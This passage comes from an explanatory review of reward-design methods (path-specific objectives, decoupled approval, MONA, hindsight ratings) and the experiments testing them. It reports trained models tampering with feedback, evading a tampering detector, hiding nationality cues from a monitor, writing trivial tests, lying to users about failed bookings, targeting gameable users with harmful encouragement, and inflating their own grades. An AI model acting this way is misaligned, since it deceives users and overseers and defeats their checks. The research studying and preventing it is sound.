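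The designers can't exclude welfare itself, since the carer would then have no reason to help. They have to leave W free and decide which routes to it are legitimate. This is easy in the running example, where only two routes lead to W, but harder in real medicine. Opioids relieve pain by acting on the nervous system, and some therapy works by teaching patients to mind their pain less. If "capacity to feel" covers all of this, the carer gets no reward for giving an ordinary painkiller. If it covers only permanent numbness, the carer can get reward by numbing the patient again every morning. The memory-damaging drug would also still beat Treat until the designers excluded its route too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

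A default that seems more sensible can make things worse. Suppose the designers want to allow anaesthesia during surgery, so they choose a default in which a competent anaesthetist always numbs the patient first. The carer then scores every plan as if the patient were numb, whether or not the plan includes anaesthetic. It gains nothing by giving the anaesthetic, and if doing so lowers the score at all, it will operate without it.

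### Harm without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to change something may still change it as a side effect. Suppose a new drug removes the cause of suffering 72% of the time, compared with 70% for Treat, but permanently deadens feeling in half of all patients. If the score is calculated as though patients could still feel, the new drug scores 0.72, so the carer prefers it. The carer does nothing to avoid the numbness, even though numbness earns it no reward.

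For this reason, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt add a third condition, that the delicate state must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions. The simulated users' preferences were unstable. One example of unintended harm is enough to show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder.

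The distinction roughly follows the ordinary idea of intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain utility, so the diagram must contain a path from the decision through the outcome to utility. The carer therefore does not intend the numbness the new drug causes. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of influence that includes such side effects. They point out that a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible has no instrumental control incentive, though its actions may still affect people.

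A side effect can also be systematic. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider a user for whom the most interesting article, given their present views, would also radicalise them. A recommender whose objective excludes every benefit of radicalising the user would still show that article, and the effect on the user would be the same as if radicalisation had been part of the objective.

### What a trial cannot measure

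A designer who has chosen the right routes may still be unable to measure the effects along them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments generally can't identify the effects that path-specific objectives use, except for effects within a single time step. The problem arises when an action changes something that affects the reward both through the delicate state and through routes that bypass it.

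Suppose inflammation both causes pain and makes nerves sensitive. A patient suffers only if inflammation is high and their nerves are sensitive, and nerves are sensitive only when inflammation is high. In a trial, inflammation falls in half the patients who take a drug and in half of those who don't. The designer treats nerve sensitivity as delicate, so the drug's score combines the inflammation each patient would have with the drug and the nerve sensitivity they would have without it.

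If the drug helps exactly those patients who would have recovered anyway, the other half still have both high inflammation and sensitive nerves, and the drug scores 0.5. If it helps exactly those who would not have recovered, nobody has both, and it scores 1. The trial results are identical in the two cases, and a larger trial couldn't distinguish them, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

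A designer with a simulator can avoid this by running the same patient twice with the same random events. Without one, the designer needs further assumptions. But poor estimates don't restore the incentive as long as the assumed value of the delicate state doesn't depend on the carer's action. A carer with a bad estimate of nerve sensitivity may choose the wrong drug, but it still gains nothing by dulling the nerves.

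### Asking about one action while taking another

Path-specific objectives need a causal model of the patient, but decoupled approval needs much less because it removes only the route from an action to the feedback on that same action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from an agent that learns from a supervisor's approval of its actions. The supervisor already considers long-term consequences when giving approval, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest expected approval.

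Suppose a nurse rates the carer's actions on a tablet. The nurse would give Treat 7 points and tampering with the tablet 1 point, but tampering adds 10 points to the next rating the tablet records. An ordinary learner receives 7 points for Treat and 11 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

Under decoupled approval, the carer draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the nurse about the other, and learns only from the answer. If it tampers half the time, half of all ratings gain the extra 10 points, whichever action the question was about. The average rating is therefore 12 (7 + 5) for treating and 6 (1 + 5) for tampering. This 6-point gap is the same as in the nurse's real opinions.

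The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every question. Uesato and colleagues concede that this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings. Suppose flattering the nurse adds 20 points to ratings of flattery and nothing to other ratings, and the nurse's honest rating of flattery is 1. If the carer flatters the nurse a fraction m of the time, flattery's average rating is 1 + 20m, which exceeds Treat's rating of 7 once m is above 0.3. The carer will therefore learn to stop flattering if it starts below that rate, and to flatter more if it starts above it. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method could still work when such actions are rare enough.

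They tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by moving a block. A program trained with access to the true rewards acted as the supervisor. The table gives results for agents trained by policy gradients, a common learning method, and for three comparisons.

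| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback that can't be corrupted | 6% | 14.8 |

Learning from approval without planning ahead removed most of the tampering. That agent no longer went looking for the blocks, but it still moved them if it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling lowered tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it, and the remaining 6% look like accidents. With another learning method, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Each result averages only two training runs.

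The tampering detector had caught nearly every case on an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval does not help when the supervisor is sincerely wrong. If a new drug only relaxes the patient's face but the nurse believes it relieves pain, the nurse will approve it whenever the carer asks.

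### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Some manipulation takes several steps. A recommender can hardly addict a user with a single post, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes, but it could do so gradually. Planning only one step ahead removes the reason to try, at the cost of making the agent less useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the usefulness by having an overseer supply the foresight. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) In state s, the agent chooses the action that maximises

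r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make that judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

In the diagram for one MONA decision, no path leads through later states or rewards to the agent's utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. An ordinary agent can have one on every later state and reward. The MONA agent still has an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, so it may gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

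The patient who holds the feeling standard but would lose it once numbed shows the difference. Over four days, an ordinary carer chooses numbing, which earns 2.94, over treatment, which earns 2.80. A MONA carer compares only the first day's scores, 0 for numbing and 0.70 for treatment, plus any approval the nurse adds. If the nurse sees no value in a patient no longer missing their feelings, the nurse adds nothing for numbing and the carer chooses treatment. But if the hospital computes the approval from the later ratings of numbed patients, it puts the missing 2.94 back into the score and the carer chooses numbing again.

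Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities, which passed on the information without triggering a monitor. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions. When the researchers instead based the approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each rewritten text, the model again hid signals of nationality in its rewrites.

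In another experiment, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well on them but badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had initially prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show how often a normally prompted model would learn to write trivial tests.

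In a third test, an agent on a small board pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' published data, that agents cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training. With MONA, they never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and cautions that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

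Under MONA, an agent also misses good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. The usual example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. MONA does not guarantee good behaviour either, since an agent may stumble on the first step of a harmful plan if that step happens to earn a high reward by itself.

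MONA doesn't address cheating that takes only one step. In the programming test, for example, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Current agents often do this, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI. Mask and Blunt are also single-step actions. If the immediate reward is for a calm face, a MONA carer will mask the patient's pain unless the nurse's disapproval outweighs the extra 0.29 that Mask earns over Treat.

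## What trained AI systems do under each kind of reward

Causal influence diagrams describe what the best possible policy would gain from, but training may never find that policy. Training may also produce a system that earns high reward without having reward as its goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses this point to object to much of the worry about agents that pursue their own reward signal. If the objection holds, rewarding an AI carer for calm faces could produce one that relieves pain without trying to raise its score.

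### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in similar situations if it led to reward. In one example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing trash and bins at those moments, so training strengthens the computations that lead to tidying. Even if the robot later works out that the button controls its training, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a plan to get the button pressed. The robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it could replace its interest in tidying with an interest in the button.

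Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. Training selects for high reward, but just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward, such as a clean floor. Evolution likewise selected for passing on genes without producing people whose main goal is to pass on genes. Some algorithms provably find the most rewarding policy, but Turner argues that the proofs don't apply to real agents, which can't safely try every action.

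The carer example shows what follows if Turner is right. Suppose the carer masks with probability x and treats otherwise, so its expected reward for a calm face is 0.95x + 0.66(1 − x). If each training step moves the log-odds of masking, log(x/(1 − x)), in the direction that raises this reward, the average push towards masking is proportional to

0.29 × x(1 − x).

Training does not push a carer that never masks toward masking. The push on a carer that masks 1% of the time is about 25 times weaker than on one that masks half the time, but it is still positive, so masking becomes more common. If the carer is instead rewarded for holding a correct belief itself, 0.29 becomes −0.70, and masking becomes rarer. The choice of reward affects behaviour even in systems that have no concept of reward.

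Turner's objection is stronger when applied to manipulation that never occurred in training. A carer that has learned only to relieve pain has no reason to invent a new way to relax faces, whereas one that has learned to seek reward does. Turner's essay does not analyse language models, which have been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. The writer gwern has also disputed the general claim, arguing in a reply cited in the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

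Researchers could test the objection by changing only what a model believes about its reward and checking whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with two copies of the same model. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks describing a grader that prefers one feature, such as a certain coding style, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

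grader gap = (how often the first copy shows the feature) − (how often the second copy does).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other party. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training because stating a grader's preference in the prompt may make the model suspect a test.

The method was applied to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap grew as reinforcement learning continued, but the gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

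The largest reported effect was on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports the same pattern in a task about falsifying regulatory reports.

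These results weaken Turner's objection but don't refute it. The late checkpoint clearly acted on beliefs about what earns reward. But Turner's definition requires a model to choose reward over the task, and the checkpoint broke its promise to finish the task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

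For the carer, the exact motive matters less than the behaviour. A system that does whatever it thinks its scorer rewards would mask pain if it believed the scorer saw only faces, even if it had never done so in training. It would stop if it believed the scorer could recognise masking.

### Training on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested observed-signal rewards on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another language model played the users and rated the replies, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

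- Users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again, and rated the model well if it encouraged them.
- Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gave better ratings later if they had done it and enjoyed it.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

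Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the method could find it only through random variation in the model's replies. The model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed to have made bookings that had failed. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

Most real users would not reward encouragement to relapse, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users in the first setting "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and to encourage only them to relapse. It did so even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

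A simplified calculation shows why a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and give 1 for encouragement and 0 for good advice, while all other users do the reverse. Good advice for everyone earns 0.98 on average, and encouragement for everyone earns 0.02. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards earns 1. The average rises by only 0.02, but every gameable user now gets harmful advice. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

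Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, even as 75% of the examples, did little to reduce the harm. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so developers relying on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the manipulation. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Similarly, a second sensor stopped the carer from masking but left it with a reason to blunt.

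The researchers also let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, although training had not rewarded any reasoning. This is a warning for designs that reward a model's own account of a person's welfare, because training on ratings had biased that account towards whatever earned good ratings. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the model's internal estimate of welfare could have been more accurate.

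All of these users were simulated. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied real evaluators and found that training on human feedback could teach models to convince people that wrong answers were right. The models answered questions and wrote programs, and the researchers could check whether the results were correct. This let them also train models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test.

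Correctness rose under the perfect reward, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering model had no incentive to explain itself well, so evaluators were often unsure whether to believe it. Even a perfect reward for welfare would face this problem. For example, a hospital that compared two carers by how often patients looked calm would choose one that masks distress over one that treats it.

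In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of release because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Trials with a small group of users had looked favourable before release, as one would expect if the users liked the flattery. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

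Later models still exploit badly specified objectives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a set of gridworld safety tests into text and found specification gaming, which means earning high reward without achieving the intended goal, in mid-sized and frontier models.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to move the reward closer to what actually happens to the user. (The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.) Someone who rates shopping advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. In this method, a language model first simulates what the user buys and whether it meets their needs, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing the result. Simplified, the two ratings are

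immediate rating: E[utility | what the user believes after the conversation]

hindsight rating: E[utility | what the simulator predicts].

An adviser can raise a rating based on the user's expectations by making the user too optimistic. This doesn't work on a rating based on simulated outcomes if the simulator ignores the adviser's claims. The simulator may make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the adviser told the user. This holds even if the adviser's own model of the world supplies the predictions, which brings the method close to a belief-based reward.

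In the main experiment, users shopped for products such as televisions. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the users had to ask. A user's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that failed their requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and utility.

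The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

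People could hardly tell the chatbots apart at first, but the outcomes were very different. This is the closest of the experiments described here to a direct comparison of the two reward designs, because the task and starting model were the same and only the information behind the feedback changed. The improvement also carried over to tests outside shopping. On one set of hallucination tests, hindsight training raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it from 0.44 to 0.43.

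The experiment let the chatbot deceive people about products, and rating it in hindsight removed much of the benefit. It did not test whether a chatbot would change what people want, because each participant received a fixed requirement. It also left a gap like the one in the booking experiment, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. A chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would therefore not get a worse rating in hindsight.

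Shopping is an easier case than care because advice about a television doesn't change the television. Liang and colleagues can keep their simulator independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. A simulator for the carer has to include the carer's action because that action changes the patient. Like a separate estimator, it also needs information about what Mask does.

### Rewarding a simulated person's feelings

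*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards a chatbot for how a simulated person feels at the end of a conversation. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model that plays the user infers how that person would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward.

Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional support benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76% to 9%, and Qwen's mathematical ability barely changed. The trained model gave more praise and showed more empathy, but still rarely gave advice. By default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from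 learning what that simulator responds well to.

For a simulated user, the emotion score is nearly a direct reading of the welfare state W, since the user has no feelings beyond those the simulator computes. For a real person, the score would be an estimate based on text. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the scores agree with an established questionnaire about relationships, but this does not establish that the agreement would hold after a chatbot had learned to maximise the scores.

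Mood is also a narrow welfare standard. The users who wanted encouragement to take drugs in Williams and colleagues' experiment might well feel better after getting it, and a reward for their final mood would then favour the same harmful reply. The new training also allowed this kind of manipulation, because the reward depended on the simulated user's feelings, which the chatbot's replies changed. The main experiments checked whether the chatbot was gaming the score by writing longer replies and found no sign of it, but they did not test whether it would try to improve users' moods by deceiving them or supporting a harmful wish. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes combining an emotional reward with an explicit limit on unsafe or distressing actions, but leaves experiments to future work.

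### Rewarding a guess at unstated needs

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) observe in *Echo-N1* that people often don't know what kind of support they need. For example, someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may prefer calm, practical ones under stress. The researchers trained a language model as a judge to infer the user's current needs from the conversation so far, then decide whether a reply meets them better than a reference reply does. A companion chatbot received a reward when the judge preferred its reply, and a second judge rewarded it for sounding human.

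The judge is a separate estimator, but unlike the one that saw only the patient's face, it sees the agent's action (the reply) and scores it before the user can react. Training used existing conversations and scored only the next reply, so the chatbot couldn't earn reward by changing the user's mood or wishes, though it could still do so by exploiting the judge's errors.

Some judge designs were easy to fool. One alternative judge gave each reply a single number instead of reasoning in words. It picked the better of two replies 98% of the time on familiar data and 78% on unfamiliar data. The reasoning judge scored 93% and 69%, although it had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. Yet the chatbot trained with the numerical judge soon wrote replies of the maximum length, regardless of quality, while the one trained with the reasoning judge improved steadily without that collapse.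 Similarly, a judge that assessed whether language sounded human, without considering the rest of the conversation, was right about 91% of the time, but the chatbot trained on it wrote natural sentences that made little sense in context.

Good replies in the training data tended to be longer, so length was useful evidence of quality until the chatbot could choose how long to make its replies. An estimator's accuracy on ordinary replies therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be once an agent is trying to score well.

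Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the numerical judge's continuous score with a pass or fail delayed the gaming, because it made small errors in the judge's assessments harder to exploit. This is compatible with the earlier result that a pass mark can encourage a carer to blur its evidence, since the agent in that case controlled the evidence behind its own belief.

The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 long simulated conversations, versus none for the model it started from and 4 for a larger commercial companion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the conversations for progress towards meeting the user's needs. It had also helped create the judge's training data and the reference replies, so its biases may have influenced both the training and the result. The scoring penalised faults such as lecturing and indifference, but the reported comparisons did not measure whether the chatbot manipulated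 users.

### Models that grade themselves

A designer who wants to reward the agent's own belief might simply ask a language model how well it did and use the answer as the reward. Africa and Ting tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and summarised news articles. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

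- An external score set the reward, and the model did not grade itself.
- The model graded itself, but the external score still set the reward.
- The model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the third condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was only about 0.05. With an external reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The link to reward can explain the difference of 0.37. The remaining gap of 0.55 is partly overconfidence, but the accuracy measure may also inflate it, because it counts words shared with a reference summary and a good summary can use different words.

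Grade inflation was smaller where the right answer was clear, at about 0.20 for film reviews. The models could also do the task while inflating their grades. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right and still gave itself grades that were too high.

This doesn't refute the argument for belief-based rewards, which requires the reward to use the same probabilities that the agent plans with. A self-grade is instead one of the model's actions, because the model writes it. A carer rewarded for reporting that its patient is well can write that report while its internal estimate still indicates that the patient is in pain. Africa and Ting add that removing the link between grades and reward may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.
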